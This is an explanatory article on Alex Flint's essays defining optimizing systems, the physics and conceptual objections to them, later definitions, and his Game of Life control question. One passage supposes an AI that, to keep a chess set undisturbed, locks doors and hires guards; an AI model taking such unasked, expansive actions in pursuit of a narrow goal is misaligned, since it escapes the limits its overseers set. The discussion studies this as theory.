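# Alex Flint on optimization, agency and knowledge

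## What does Alex Flint mean by an optimizing system?

Alex Flint writes about AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what people want. Between June 2020 and July 2021, he published a series of essays on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites where much of the field's informal theory appears. In them, he asks what optimization, agency and knowledge are when described as physical processes. He defines optimization in *The ground of optimization* (June 2020).

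### The agent model and its troubles

Much of the theory of intelligent machines starts from what Flint calls the agent model. In this model, an agent receives observations from its environment and sends actions back, but is otherwise separate from it. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, has this structure. In *Beware over-use of the agent model*, Flint grants that the model is a good abstraction but worries that people who use no other model cannot tell which features belong to the model and which to the world. Engineers who believe that every intelligent thing is fundamentally an agent will go on to build agents. In *Pitfalls of the agent model* (April 2021), he examined one such feature, the assumption that an agent's rule for choosing actions never changes.

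Flint took much of this from Demski and Garrabrant, two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, touches only the controller and can hold the entire game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is too small to store an accurate model of the world, can reason about and alter herself, and is made of the same stuff as everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic". The standard formal model of a dualistic agent is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which weighs up every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so it could not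 exist in any of the worlds it reasons about.

Ordinary decision theory fails in Emmy's situation. For example, suppose an agent must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. If the agent understands its own workings, it may already know that it will take the $5. To compare the options, it then needs the probability of some result given that it takes the $10. But taking the $10 has probability zero, so the formula gives 0/0.

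An agent that works with proofs can do worse. Suppose it looks for a proof that taking the $5 pays more than taking the $10, takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If P had a proof, a long enough search would find it and the agent would take the $5. P would then be true, because an "if" statement about taking the $10 counts as true when the agent doesn't take it. So if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, whenever one can prove this about a sentence, one can prove the sentence itself. P therefore has a proof, and the agent takes the $5. Flint reads Demski and Garrabrant as listing the problems that arise when one starts from an "optimizer" separate from what it optimizes.

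An older measure of optimization also starts from an agent. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (October 2008) Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, ranks all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and counts those at least as good as the one that actually happened. The power of the optimization, in bits, is then

log₂ (number of all outcomes ÷ number of outcomes at least as good).

An outcome in the best millionth scores about 20 bits. But an outside observer has to guess the preferences, and a random-looking string of thirty coin flips may be exactly what some mind wanted. Yudkowsky replies that the hypothesis of a mind must improve predictions by enough to justify its added complexity, and that no simpler mechanical description may do as well. He adds that this hypothesis tends to predict best where disturbing a system ruins one's predictions of the intermediate steps but not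 of the narrow final result. Yudkowsky offers this as advice on when to describe something as an optimizer, and Flint makes a very similar condition his definition.

### The definition and its three measures

Flint defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to evolve from any of a set of starting configurations, the basin of attraction, into a much smaller target configuration set. It must also keep heading for the same target set if an outside change to its state (a perturbation) occurs on the way. The system includes both the thing doing the work and the thing it works on, and the set of all states this whole could be in is its configuration space. Flint acknowledges that this definition is very close to what mathematicians call a dynamical system with an attractor.

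One of his examples is a sealed chamber that contains a building crew, food, materials and a blueprint. If someone breaks in at night and removes a wall, the crew will put it back the next day, but if someone thoroughly scrambles the atoms in the chamber, there will be no crew left to rebuild it. Every basin has a limit like this, and Flint says that an optimizing system "dies" when it leaves its basin. He describes an existential catastrophe as life on Earth leaving its basin. Even an undisturbed chamber eventually runs out of power and decays into a uniform gas, so he suggests either assuming an outside power source or considering only behaviour up to a fixed time.

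Flint compares optimizing systems on three measures. Robustness is how many kinds of perturbation, and how large, the system can absorb. A self-driving car still reaches its destination if someone moves it to another street, but not if someone scrambles its critical code. Duality is how far the system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. A system made up of a robot and the vase it moves around divides easily. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target while leaving it an optimizing system. For example, changing a few of the robot's memory cells could make it take the vase to another spot. Flint gives no units for these measures, so they allow comparisons between similar systems but don't produce a score like the one Yudkowsky's formula gives.

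### A program that finds the square root of two

Flint's simplest example is a few lines of Python that find √2 by gradient descent, repeatedly stepping downhill on the function (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is √2. At each step, the program subtracts 0.001 times the function's slope, 4x(x² − 2), from the current estimate.

If the program starts at x = 1, the slope is 4 × 1 × (1 − 2) = −4, so the next estimate is 1.004. After a hundred steps the estimate is about 1.29. If we then pause the program and overwrite that 1.29 with 5, the slope is 4 × 5 × 23 = 460, and the next three estimates are 4.54, 4.20 and 3.94. About 130 steps after the interruption the estimate is below 1.5 again, and it goes on to settle at 1.41421356. Most programs would crash or print a wrong answer if somebody overwrote a central variable halfway through a run, but this one reaches the same answer in a different number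 of steps.

Flint describes the basin as every number that the computer can represent, and he calls the first guess "any number whatsoever". He does not calculate where the basin ends, so the figures below come from a separate calculation based on his code. One step turns x into x × (1.008 − 0.004x²). The multiplier in parentheses falls to zero at x ≈ 15.87, so the first step from any larger x gives a negative number. It reaches −1 at x ≈ 22.4, and from any start beyond that, each step lands further from zero than the last.

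| Starting value | Where the program ends |
|---|---|
| Exactly 0 | Stays at 0, where the slope is zero |
| Between 0 and about 15.9 | √2 |
| Between about 15.9 and 21.0 | −√2 |
| Between about 21.0 and 22.4 | √2 or −√2, in alternating bands |
| Beyond about 22.4 | Diverges |

Negative starts mirror these, so a small negative start ends at −√2. A start at 23 goes to −25.5, then to 40.5, then to −225, and a few steps later the numbers are too large for the machine. A start within about a billionth of zero ends the run immediately, because the program halts when the slope is below 10⁻⁸.

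So Flint's claim about the basin is too strong, and far too strong if taken literally. Computers space their representable numbers very unevenly. In the usual 64-bit format, almost half of them lie inside that sliver and almost half lie beyond 22.4, so fewer than one in a hundred lead to √2. This doesn't undermine the definition, since Flint himself holds that all basins are finite. But it shows that one can be quite wrong about the extent of a basin, even for an eight-line program whose every step can be inspected.

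The same program illustrates retargetability. Changing the 2 that the slope formula subtracts to a 3 makes the estimate settle at √3, about 1.732, with the same ability to recover from interference. In binary, this changes only one bit, while many other one-bit changes to the code would break it. Describing the program only by where its estimate lies on the number line leaves out both kinds of change. Flint insists that the configuration space be the physical states of the whole computer, so that the analysis covers a complete system and not just an inert part that something outside it is optimizing.

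### Balls, trees and satellites

A ball in a valley is a weak optimizing system. It comes to rest at the bottom wherever on the slopes it starts, even if it is nudged as it rolls, but not if it is turned into a cube or a barrier is put across the slope. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier and deal with many other obstacles that gravity alone would not overcome. The valley with the robot is therefore more robust, and Flint concludes that optimization comes in degrees.

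The robot also adds new weaknesses. Hardly any microscopic change would stop a ball from rolling downhill on its own, but one wrong bit in the robot's memory may disable the robot. A different small change, flipping a sign in the right calculation, would make the robot carry the ball to the highest point in the valley just as skillfully. Flint suggests that this sort of change "may point to a concept with some similarity to that of an agent", meaning a system that someone can redirect from one target to another while it stays robust. He doesn't develop the idea further in the essay, and it is far from a definition of agency.

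The tree is Flint's main evidence that optimization does not need an optimizer. In his example, a sealed plot, 100 metres on each side, contains soil, air and a single seed. Whether it starts with the seed or with a tree of any size, the plot evolves towards configurations that contain a full-grown tree. There are many such configurations, since the branches can fork in countless ways, but they are a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange the same atoms. The tree keeps growing if it loses a branch, and it can sprout a new trunk if the old one is cut through at the base. No robot could recover as well from comparable damage.

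Flint concludes that the tree does not divide into an optimizing part and an optimized part. Natural selection explains how such seeds came to exist, but it is not something inside the plot that makes this tree grow. DNA looks like a better candidate for the optimizing part, because it stays fixed while the tree grows and small changes to it can matter a great deal. But every cell has its own copy, so damage to a few copies makes little difference, and DNA does nothing without the cell's machinery and the water and energy that the whole tree collects. The lack of a separate optimizing part also makes the tree hard to retarget, because changing the shape of its leaves would require editing the genes in all of its cells at once.

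Flint gives moving billiard balls as an example of something that is not an optimizing system. If someone moves one ball a few inches while the others are bouncing around, they will probably all come to rest in quite different places, because the system does not tend toward any particular arrangement. This conclusion depends on describing the table by where the balls end up. If the configuration also includes their speeds, as it does when Flint nudges the ball in the valley, then friction takes the table from a vast number of moving states to the much smaller set in which every ball is still, however the balls are disturbed on the way. Critics have disputed the definition on this ground, among others.

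Flint's treatment of satellites is inconsistent. He first says that a satellite in orbit is not an optimizing system, since a push puts it into a new orbit and it has no tendency to return to the old one. Later in the same essay, when he translates his terms into those of dynamical systems theory, he uses a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, which he describes as a system that settles into a stable loop through states in its target set. His first claim is the right one, because a limit cycle of this stable kind pulls nearby paths towards itself and an ideal orbit does not. A pendulum clock would have been a better example, because if someone pushes the pendulum a little too hard, the mechanism brings it back to its usual arc within a few swings.

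### The bottle cap and the liver

Flint tested his definition on two problem cases for earlier definitions. Daniel Filan, in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (August 2018), argued against the idea that a system optimizes a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or behaved randomly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle far more reliably than no cap would, but it is only a rigid lid. Filan, who credits Demski with the example, admits that it does not refute Yudkowsky, because "rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of a cap than "optimizer". That reply does not work for his second case, a liver, because livers are complicated. Without a liver, its owner would die and stop earning money, so by the definition Filan criticizes, the liver optimizes its owner's bank balance.

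Flint's answer about the bottle cap is convincing. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the basin and the target set are the same, and nothing evolves from a larger set into a smaller one. A water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

Flint declines to say whether a person's liver is an optimizer. He says the person together with the surrounding economy is an optimizing system, since people overcome all sorts of obstacles to earning money. (He notes that a bank balance has no upper limit, so the system moves in a direction with no fixed end point, which fits awkwardly with a definition based on target sets.) He compares asking whether the liver does the optimizing to looking at a planet and its star and asking which of them is doing the orbiting. He would drop the notion of an optimizer and ask only about whole systems.

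Filan replied that this missed his point. He thinks a liver clearly is an optimizer, because it performs its tasks reliably and keeps the body's chemistry steady, but he denies that it optimizes income. Flint's own terms can express this distinction better than Flint's answer did. The liver and the blood that passes through it form a system that returns to a narrow range of chemical states after a meal or a drink, and that target set does not involve money. Flint's definition cannot supply what Filan wanted most, which is a way to tell from a program's source code, without running it, whether the program is optimizing. The definition concerns how a system responds to disturbances, and the square-root program shows that working this out from the code alone can take a lot of calculation.

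Filan has since found a case that favours Flint. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* (May 2024), he imagines himself playing a good game of Go while the Go master Shin Jinseo stands unseen behind him, ready to take over if he blunders or vanishes. If Filan were removed, his side would be more likely to win. By the kind of definition he had criticised in 2018, he is not playing to win, which is absurd. He thinks Flint's definition gives the right result, though perhaps only against a weaker opponent. That definition depends on whether play keeps heading towards a win after setbacks, which one can judge without imagining the game with Filan removed.

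### Between AI services and agents

Flint relates optimizing systems to Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services. According to Flint, Drexler points out that the most economically important AI systems are not goal-directed agents, and that agents are a tiny part of the range of possible intelligent systems. Flint treats optimizing systems as a narrower class than AI services but a broader one than agents. A neural network that identifies faces in a single pass is an AI system but not an optimizing system, while a robot that moves a ball to a chosen place is a goal-directed agent. His example of an optimizing system that is not an agent is a tree, and he names no AI system of this kind. He thinks optimizing systems deserve study of their own because they could reshape the world, and a search confined to agents would miss some of them.

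## Does the definition of an optimizing system survive its critics?

### Entropy

The most serious objection to Flint's definition comes from physics. Flint describes an optimizing system as physically closed, but many microscopic states of a closed system (each specifying the exact position and momentum of every particle) cannot evolve into a few. The laws of physics are reversible, so two different microscopic states never turn into the same one. More precisely, in classical mechanics, a set of states keeps the same volume in the space of all possible states as it evolves (Liouville's theorem).

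If nine tenths of a basin of attraction, by volume, ends up in the target set, the target set must be at least nine tenths as large as the basin, because those states still take up as much volume as they did at the start. Flint requires the target set to be much smaller than the basin.

*The ground of optimization* offers two remedies, an outside power source and a time limit, but for a different problem, the eventual decay of every sealed chamber. The time limit solves the problem of decay but not that of volume, which stays the same at every moment. A target reached within an hour has to be as large, compared with the basin, as one reached after a billion years.

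Flint's tree seems to avoid this only because he compares full-grown trees with all arrangements of the same atoms, most of which are gas. His definition requires comparing them with the basin, which contains only arrangements with a seed or a living tree. One reader of the essay illustrated the problem with a sealed box of soil, air and fungal spores. Growing mushrooms release heat that cannot leave the box, and a warm box of mushrooms has far more possible microscopic states than a cool box of spores and nutrients.

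The problem goes away if the system is open or if we count only some of its variables. Take an object that can be in position 0 or 1, and a blank memory cell that reads 0. A reversible operation swaps their contents, so the object always ends at 0 and the memory ends with the object's original value. The object's two possible states have become one, but the object and the memory together still have two, because the memory now records where the object started. Reusing the same cell could set the next object to 1, so the process needs a supply of blank cells. In general, a process that narrows down an object's state by some number of bits must transfer at least that many bits to something else, unless it already contains information about the object.

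Daniel C, in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (December 2025), describes three ways an agent can meet this requirement. It can release waste heat into its environment. It can store the information in its own memory, like Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts gas molecules by opening and closing a door. Or it can use information it already shares with the object. If the memory cell above starts as a copy of the object's position, flipping the object whenever the memory reads 1 always leaves the object at 0, and the memory doesn't change.

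Flint's definition therefore fails as he worded it, but the repair keeps all his examples. The building crew needs a source of energy and somewhere for its heat to go, and the target set should consist of arrangements of the house, ignoring the motion of each air molecule. Flint wanted to study complete systems so that nobody would have to single out the part "being optimized", but the repair requires someone to choose which variables count. This choice doesn't bring back a separate optimizer, because one can describe a tree by its shape and ignore its heat without deciding which part of the tree does the optimizing.

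### Which variables count?

The choice of variables can change whether a system counts as optimizing. Flint says that the universe as a whole is at most an extremely weak optimizing system, because the uniform gas it is heading for takes up nearly all of its possible states. Vivek Hebbar replied in a comment on the essay that this depends on what counts as a state. If a state is a large-scale description, such as a map of temperatures, the universe goes from a huge number of states to perhaps only one, which makes it "an extremely powerful optimizer". If a state is an exact microscopic arrangement, the target set is the same as the basin, and no optimization takes place.

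Another reader showed that this freedom lets someone add 100 imaginary switches to the description of any system and stipulate that they all go to zero at every step. This makes the basin 2¹⁰⁰ times as large without enlarging the target set. In the discussion under his essay, Flint suggested measuring the degree of optimization by comparing the sizes of these two sets. By that measure, adding the switches makes the system an enormously strong optimizer, even though nothing in the world has changed.

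Flint can rule out imaginary switches because he requires configurations to be physical, but he cannot dismiss real ones so easily. A program that keeps filling a megabyte of memory with zeros takes any of 2^8,000,000 starting contents to a single result, and it clears any other values that someone writes there. Flint's square-root program narrows down only one 64-bit number. Erasing memory is a dull task, but it scores higher than finding a square root on both the size ratio and the number of variables someone can disturb.

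Hebbar's own example is a metal bar that is hot at one end. The bar's temperature evens out from any starting distribution that doesn't vaporize it, so the bar is an optimizing system. It is also more robust than an AI system, since removing a speck of metal won't stop the bar from conducting heat, while removing a speck of a computer might disable it. Hebbar liked the definition but worried that it would be hard to apply to AI. A program might incidentally keep the average size of a neural network's weights within some range, and might also pursue something that looks like a dangerous sub-goal. Both would count as optimization under the definition, and people would still have to decide which one to worry about.

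Dovetail, Alex Altair's research group, accepts this consequence. In *Defining optimization*, the group counts simple attractors as optimizers and says agents are the more interesting class. The unfinished online note *Robust Constraint* rejects Flint's definition as "way too lenient" because it includes a ball rolling downhill. Dovetail's position is more reasonable, since a broad category can still be useful if it has good subdivisions. Flint's idea of retargetability provides one. Altering a few memory cells can give a robot a new destination, whereas no microscopic change would make the metal bar settle with one end hot. But a thermostat is also very easy to retarget, so retargetability doesn't pick out the dangerous systems either.

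The boundary of the system raises a similar question. Air drag slowly brings down a satellite in low orbit, so a satellite without thrusters tends towards a state that one reader described as scorched junk on the Earth's surface. If the satellite has thrusters that hold it in a chosen orbit, drag is a perturbation that they correct. This is a smaller problem for the definition than it seems, because adding thrusters changes the physical system. The satellite with thrusters returns to its orbit only until the fuel runs out, and then it falls, so the description needs Flint's time limit.

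### Goals without a target set

Flint's definition divides configurations into those in the target set and those outside it, but some goals have no such dividing line. One reader gave the example of a traveller who wants to go as fast as possible and will try to go faster whatever speed they reach. Flint had noticed the same awkwardness with a bank balance.

Choosing a speed threshold rescues the definition, but the choice is arbitrary. The configurations in which the traveller is moving at 100 km/h or more form a target set, and so do those at 200 km/h or more. The full list of thresholds is a ranking of configurations by speed. The reader therefore asked why Flint didn't use a utility function, which gives every configuration a number, and add perturbations to that. In the discussion, Flint moved towards accepting a preference ordering, provided that something replaced the size of the target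 set as a measure of how tightly the system constrains its outcome. Without such a measure, a rock alone in a box would count as a perfect optimizer of a constant utility function.

A harder case is an AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in one position for as long as possible, and which stops caring once anyone disturbs the pieces. The target set is the same as the basin, as it is for the bottle cap, so Flint's test classifies them the same way. Yet this AI, unlike the bottle cap, might lock the doors and hire guards to keep the pieces from being disturbed.

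The definition can cover this activity if the configuration includes the surroundings. Configurations with a burglar at the window then evolve into a smaller set in which the building is secure and the board is untouched. A bottle cap does nothing comparable. But a secure building is not the AI's ultimate goal, so an observer could find the optimization and still misjudge the goal. A utility function over single configurations wouldn't help much, because the board already has the top score at the start. Scoring whole histories by how long the position lasts would be better.

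*Robust Constraint* offers another definition, in which a set of constraints is robust if every state compatible with it still meets some standard after a given number of steps. Locked doors can satisfy this condition for the chess set, and the condition doesn't require anything to move from a large set of states into a smaller one. However, the bottle cap satisfies it too, and excluding the bottle cap was one of the clearest successes of Flint's definition.

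### Solvers that never iterate

A program can minimize a function without gradually improving an estimate. To minimize (x − 3)², it can use algebra to find the slope, 2x − 6, then set this to zero and solve to get x = 3. One reader asked why this shouldn't count as optimization. The program has no running estimate that moves towards the answer, and if someone changes the 6 to an 8 partway through, it prints 4 instead of 3 and never corrects the error.

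Flint called this a fascinating case and asked why it was a problem for the definition to involve time. The reader answered that the problem of minimizing a function doesn't involve time, so it would be surprising if the definition of optimization had to.

Strictly speaking, Flint's definition doesn't exclude this program. The program replaces whatever number the output cell holds with 3, so many starting states lead to one final state along that variable. By this standard, any program that stores a fixed answer is an optimizing system, which is the leniency problem again. A better reply is that solving an optimization problem is different from being an optimizing system. Solving the problem depends on whether the answer is right, while being an optimizing system depends on what happens when someone interferes. The algebraic solver gets the right answer but copes poorly with interference.

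Anyone using the definition to find dangerous systems could therefore miss a machine that computes a harmful plan in one step for others to carry out. This gap is probably not large. The world is noisy, so most ambitious plans need correction along the way, and whatever makes those corrections will be part of an optimizing system.

Cases that mix iteration with other steps are more troublesome. Programs that calculate the eigenvalues of a matrix (numbers that summarise how it stretches space) often break the problem into a series of smaller ones, solve each by iteration, and combine the results without iterating. If an AI system worked like this, giving every inner loop the right target would not guarantee that the whole system had the right target.

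### Attractors, agents and learning

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, wrote a detailed critique of the essay for LessWrong's retrospective on posts from 2020. The organisers awarded her $200 for it, according to the *2020 Review* discussion thread.

Kosoy first observes that Flint has defined what mathematicians already call an attractor, a set of states that a system tends to evolve towards from many different starting conditions and stays near if slightly disturbed. Flint acknowledges the connection but says he hasn't found out whether the theory of attractors covers systems that converge along only some of their dimensions. Kosoy replies that covering such systems is completely standard.

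She also argues that the words "despite perturbations" are redundant. If a perturbation leaves a system inside its basin, the system will by definition still reach the target. The square-root program supports this, since overwriting its estimate with 18 would send it to −√2, just as starting at 18 would. Anyone with a complete map of the basin could predict the effect of any single perturbation. The words matter only if the perturbations keep coming, because a ball that is kicked every second may never leave the valley and never settle at the bottom.

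Kosoy is right that the mathematics is old. The entropy objection applies to it as well, since a closed system that preserves volume cannot have an attractor smaller than its basin. Flint adds the proposal to apply this mathematics to the worker and the work together, which lets him treat a tree and a building crew in the same terms.

Her main criticism is that the definition omits learning, which she considers essential to AI. She proposes that agency is optimization plus learning. An agent can steer any universe in a whole class towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in. If researchers ignore learning and study "optimization risks" in general, she says, they will have to include pandemics, runaway global warming and the possibility that a particle accelerator triggers the collapse of the vacuum, which all need very different solutions from the risks of AI.

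Flint's framework can accommodate part of this. One can add whatever differs between the universes to the configuration, as Flint does when he puts a barrier in the ball's path. A robot that can handle unfamiliar barriers then has a basin that covers many valleys. But a ball on its own also reaches the bottom of valleys of many shapes, without learning anything about them. The definition depends only on where systems end up, so it cannot distinguish systems that get there by learning from systems that don't. Kosoy's criticism is correct, but it is a reason to add to the definition rather than abandon it. Flint explores a similar addition in his 2021 essays on knowledge, where he conjectures that accumulating knowledge is what sets agency apart.

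Learning may not separate AI from other dangers as neatly as Kosoy suggests. Bacterial populations evolve resistance to drugs their ancestors never encountered, which is arguably a kind of learning. Kosoy's criterion would need a careful definition of learning to exclude pandemics.

Kosoy also doubts that there is a class of optimizing AI systems between agents and non-agents. She points out that Flint gives no example of one and talks about trees, which are not AIs. Neural network training might be an example. It uses the same downhill steps as the square-root program, applied to a great many numbers at once, and can often recover if someone alters some of them. Few people would call the training procedure itself an agent. But Kosoy's concern is that agency can arise in systems nobody designed as agents, and this example doesn't settle whether a powerful system could avoid that.

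### Later work

Dovetail's order-based approach replaces the target set with a ranking of states. In *Order-theoretic optimization*, the group orders both states and times, and asks whether the state moves up its ranking as time passes. As in Flint's essay, there need not be an optimizer for whom the higher states are better.

Suppose a building site has four possible stages, in the order bare plot, foundations, walls, roof. A site that goes from bare plot to foundations and one that goes from walls to roof have both moved up, but the ordering alone doesn't show which optimized more strongly. Comparing them requires more information, such as the number of ways to arrange the materials at each stage. The table below applies Yudkowsky's formula to two invented sets of these counts, each totaling 1,000 arrangements.

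| Stage | Arrangements, case 1 | Bits | Arrangements, case 2 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare plot | 900 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Foundations | 90 | 3.3 | 400 | 1.0 |
| Walls | 9 | 6.6 | 99 | 3.3 |
| Roof | 1 | 10.0 | 1 | 10.0 |

In case 1, laying the foundations and adding the roof each gain about 3.3 bits. In case 2, laying the foundations gains 1 bit and adding the roof gains nearly 7. The ordering is the same in both cases. An agent choosing between guaranteed walls and an even chance of a roof or a bare plot would also need to know how much better each stage is than the one before.

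An ordering works well for the traveller who always wants to go faster, because it doesn't have to include a best state. It works less well for the chess set, which starts in the best state and never moves up. It also doesn't cover perturbations, so we still need Flint's idea of robustness to tell whether the crew would rebuild a fallen wall. And whatever state a system ends in, one can always invent an ordering afterwards that ranks that state highest. *Defining optimization* mentions this problem. Dovetail doesn't consider it serious but thinks a good definition should resolve it.

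*Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* (March 2026), a post that links to Flint's essay, starts from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's term "scaffolded reproducers" for things like viruses, which reproduce only by using outside machinery. By analogy, a scaffolded optimizer is an entity that relies on outside machinery to achieve a goal despite obstacles, as long as the obstacles stay within its "tolerance region". This region resembles Flint's basin of attraction, but it belongs to an entity with a boundary, whereas Flint would study the virus and the cell together. His approach avoids the question of which one is "really" optimizing, but it gives no way to express that the copying benefits the virus and harms the cell.

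Flint suggested applying his definition to alignment. In his proposal, an AI added to a system that contains a person pursuing a goal is aligned with that person, in a limited sense, if it leaves the system's target set unchanged but makes the system reach it faster or more robustly. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (May 2026), which links to Flint's essay, argues that people's goals are partly undetermined and open to manipulation, and that it is hard to find a principled line between changing them through good advice and through manipulation. This is a problem for Flint's proposal, because if a person hasn't fully settled what they want before the AI arrives, there is no definite target set for the AI to leave unchanged.

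## Can a small pattern determine the state of a whole world?

Flint's definition of an optimizing system applies to one system at a time, such as a tree or a building crew. In May 2021 he asked whether the laws of an entire world allow something small to shape everything else in it. He posed this question for a very simple artificial world in *Agency in Conway's Game of Life* (Flint, 2021).

### The Game of Life and the control question

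The mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life, usually just called Life. It is a grid of square cells, each either on or off. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals, and all cells update together at each step:

- A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on. Otherwise it turns off.
- A cell that is off turns on if exactly three of its neighbours are on. Otherwise it stays off.

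In a row of three "on" cells in an otherwise empty grid, the two end cells have one "on" neighbour each, so they turn off. The middle cell has two and stays on. The cells directly above and below it have three each and turn on, so the row becomes a column, and at the next step it becomes a row again. A two-by-two block never changes. A five-cell pattern called a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Enthusiasts have assembled gliders and other parts into logic gates and a universal computer.

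Flint's control question is whether we can choose the starting state of one corner of the grid so that the whole grid resembles a giant smiley face after 10⁶⁰ steps. The grid is 10³⁰ cells on a side and the corner is 10²⁰ cells on a side, which is one part in 10²⁰ of the area. All the other cells start at random, and we have to choose the corner's state without seeing them.

Influences in Life travel at most one cell per step, so there is time to cross the grid 10³⁰ times. But the grid has 10⁶⁰ cells, so a single machine handling one cell at a time would have only one step for each. Many machines would have to work at once, and most would have to be built outside the corner.

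### What counts as success?

Readers soon showed that no corner pattern can succeed every time. Richard Kennaway pointed out in the comments on Flint's essay that the rest of the grid might be empty except for a copy of the pattern in the opposite corner, rotated by 180 degrees. The grid would then look the same upside down, and it would stay that way because Life's rules are the same in every orientation. It could therefore never become a smiley face, which looks different upside down. Charlie Steiner gave the more general case of a rival pattern elsewhere in the grid that is built to draw a frowning face.

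Flint therefore required success only in most cases, but the essay gives the threshold as at least 99% of random surroundings in the main text and at least 1% in the appendix. Under the lower figure, a fragile pattern that nearly always fails would qualify.

Rivals are too rare to be a reason to prefer the lower figure. Oscar Cunningham, a Life enthusiast, explained in the comments how to estimate which patterns arise by chance. A block of n cells has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of being in a particular state, and the grid has about as many positions for the block as it has cells. We can expect a grid of 10⁶⁰ cells to contain any given block of up to about 199 cells, enough for a 14-by-14 square. (Cunningham's figure of about 398 cells is for a grid 10⁶⁰ cells on a side, far larger than Flint's.) A particular block of 1,000 cells would turn up in about one grid in 10²⁴¹, and an intelligent rival would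 presumably need many more cells than that.

The choice of target must also be limited, because almost all final states are unreachable. The whole grid has 2^(10⁶⁰) possible states, but the corner has only 2^(10⁴⁰), and for any given surroundings, each state of the corner leads to exactly one final state. Flint therefore chooses a target with a short description and accepts a final state that is close to it.

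The short description matters more here than accepting errors. Even if we accepted errors in up to 1% of the cells, each final state would be close enough to about 2^(0.08 × 10⁶⁰) targets, and almost every target would still be out of reach. Accepting errors helps with a different problem, which is that some states of Life have no possible predecessor.

### Clearing the ash

The main practical obstacle is debris. A random region of Life soon settles into what enthusiasts call ash, a scattering of small patterns that stay fixed or repeat. Our pattern would have to clear this ash before it could draw anything. A machine in Life can examine an object only by making something collide with it, and as Cunningham noted, an unexpected collision creates more debris to clear.

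Hobbyists were working on this years before Flint's essay. In the forum thread *Life inside the game of life*, a contributor called itaibn described firing gliders one after another along the same line at simulated ash. Gliders sent every 200 or 1,000 steps seemed to open a narrow path, in some runs 10,000 cells long, while gliders sent every 30 or 100 steps did not. At 200-step intervals, each extra cell of path took about 20 gliders, or 4,000 steps. Firing alternate batches along two neighbouring lines seemed at first to open a wider path, but after further experiments, itaibn reported in January 2015 that it didn't work. Results varied a lot by chance, and itaibn used no statistical tests.

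Another contributor to the thread doubted that any foolproof method exists, but added that a self-copying machine doesn't need one. If its attempts to copy itself fail less than half the time, the number of machines will still grow.

Cunningham tried a wider path in 2021, slowly firing gliders along twenty adjacent lines and hoping each collision would destroy more ash than it made. This produced a "stalagmite of ash", as a similar experiment by another reader had. Dave Greene, who has co-written a book about Life, later reported that experiments up to October 2021 had made a workable clearing mechanism look much more likely, though still not proven. Greene thought it could be reliable enough for a very slow smiley-face builder to succeed more than 99% of the time.

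*Everything in Conway's Game of Life can be constructed from 15 gliders* (2022) reports a later result from November 2022, when enthusiasts showed that 15 gliders are enough to build any pattern that gliders can build. The distances between the gliders encode the design. This doesn't settle the control question, because the method needs an enormous amount of empty space. Those distances take millions of binary digits to write down, while the width of Flint's whole grid takes only 100.

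### Would the pattern have to be an AI?

Flint's candidate solution is an AI made of Life cells that would sense its surroundings, form hypotheses about them and act to bring about the smiley face. He conjectures that any pattern that comes to control a region much larger than itself does so through perception, cognition and action that are "recognizably AI-like", and calls this the AI hypothesis. He counts only patterns that could arrange matter into an arbitrary simple shape, which excludes an exploding star even though it affects a huge region.

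Flint suggests that if the hypothesis is true, we could define an AI by its influence instead of its intelligence, as a pattern that starts small but whose initial state strongly affects the eventual shape of a much larger region. People usually measure intelligence by how a system responds to what it observes, but a pattern spreading across a Life grid has no clear boundary where observations come in and actions go out. However, this definition would make the hypothesis true by definition, so we couldn't test it or learn anything from it about perception or cognition.

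The commenter itaibn0, who ran the glider experiments, argued that the hypothesis is probably wrong about Life. Ash is much the same everywhere, so if some routine can clear it, that routine should work across the whole grid. Finding the routine might take great intelligence, but its designers could then build it into the corner as a fixed procedure, so the pattern itself would need very little intelligence.

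Flint replied that matter in our universe is also spread roughly evenly, yet a small device that rearranged the cosmos would seem to need something like an AI. itaibn0 answered that our universe is even only on the largest scales. On smaller scales it contains things as different as stars, planets and raindrops, and intelligence is useful because it can deal with that variety. Flint agreed that Life might be different. He added that if unintelligent machines could steer the future of our universe, he would rather study those than AI, since intelligence interests him for its power to influence the future.

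Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, made a related point about engineering. The random surroundings that make it hard to draw the face also make it hard to keep an AI running. An AI in Life would need to protect itself from stray gliders, clear space and copy itself. Once the equipment for that existed, a simple program could use it to keep track of its position and draw its part of the face. Methodical builders would therefore have little reason to add an AI, so the hypothesis is probably false for the control question as Flint posed it. Nobody has yet built either kind of machine, though.

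In Life, the designer knows both the rules and the statistics of the random region in advance. Vanessa Kosoy thinks an AI would have to achieve its goal while also learning the rules or finding patterns in its surroundings, in line with her view that agency is optimization plus learning. Her proposed fix is to fill the rest of the grid in a way that favours regions with some hidden regularity, instead of making every cell an independent coin flip. A fixed routine would then be much less likely to work everywhere. This makes the AI hypothesis more plausible but also less surprising, because success now requires learning.

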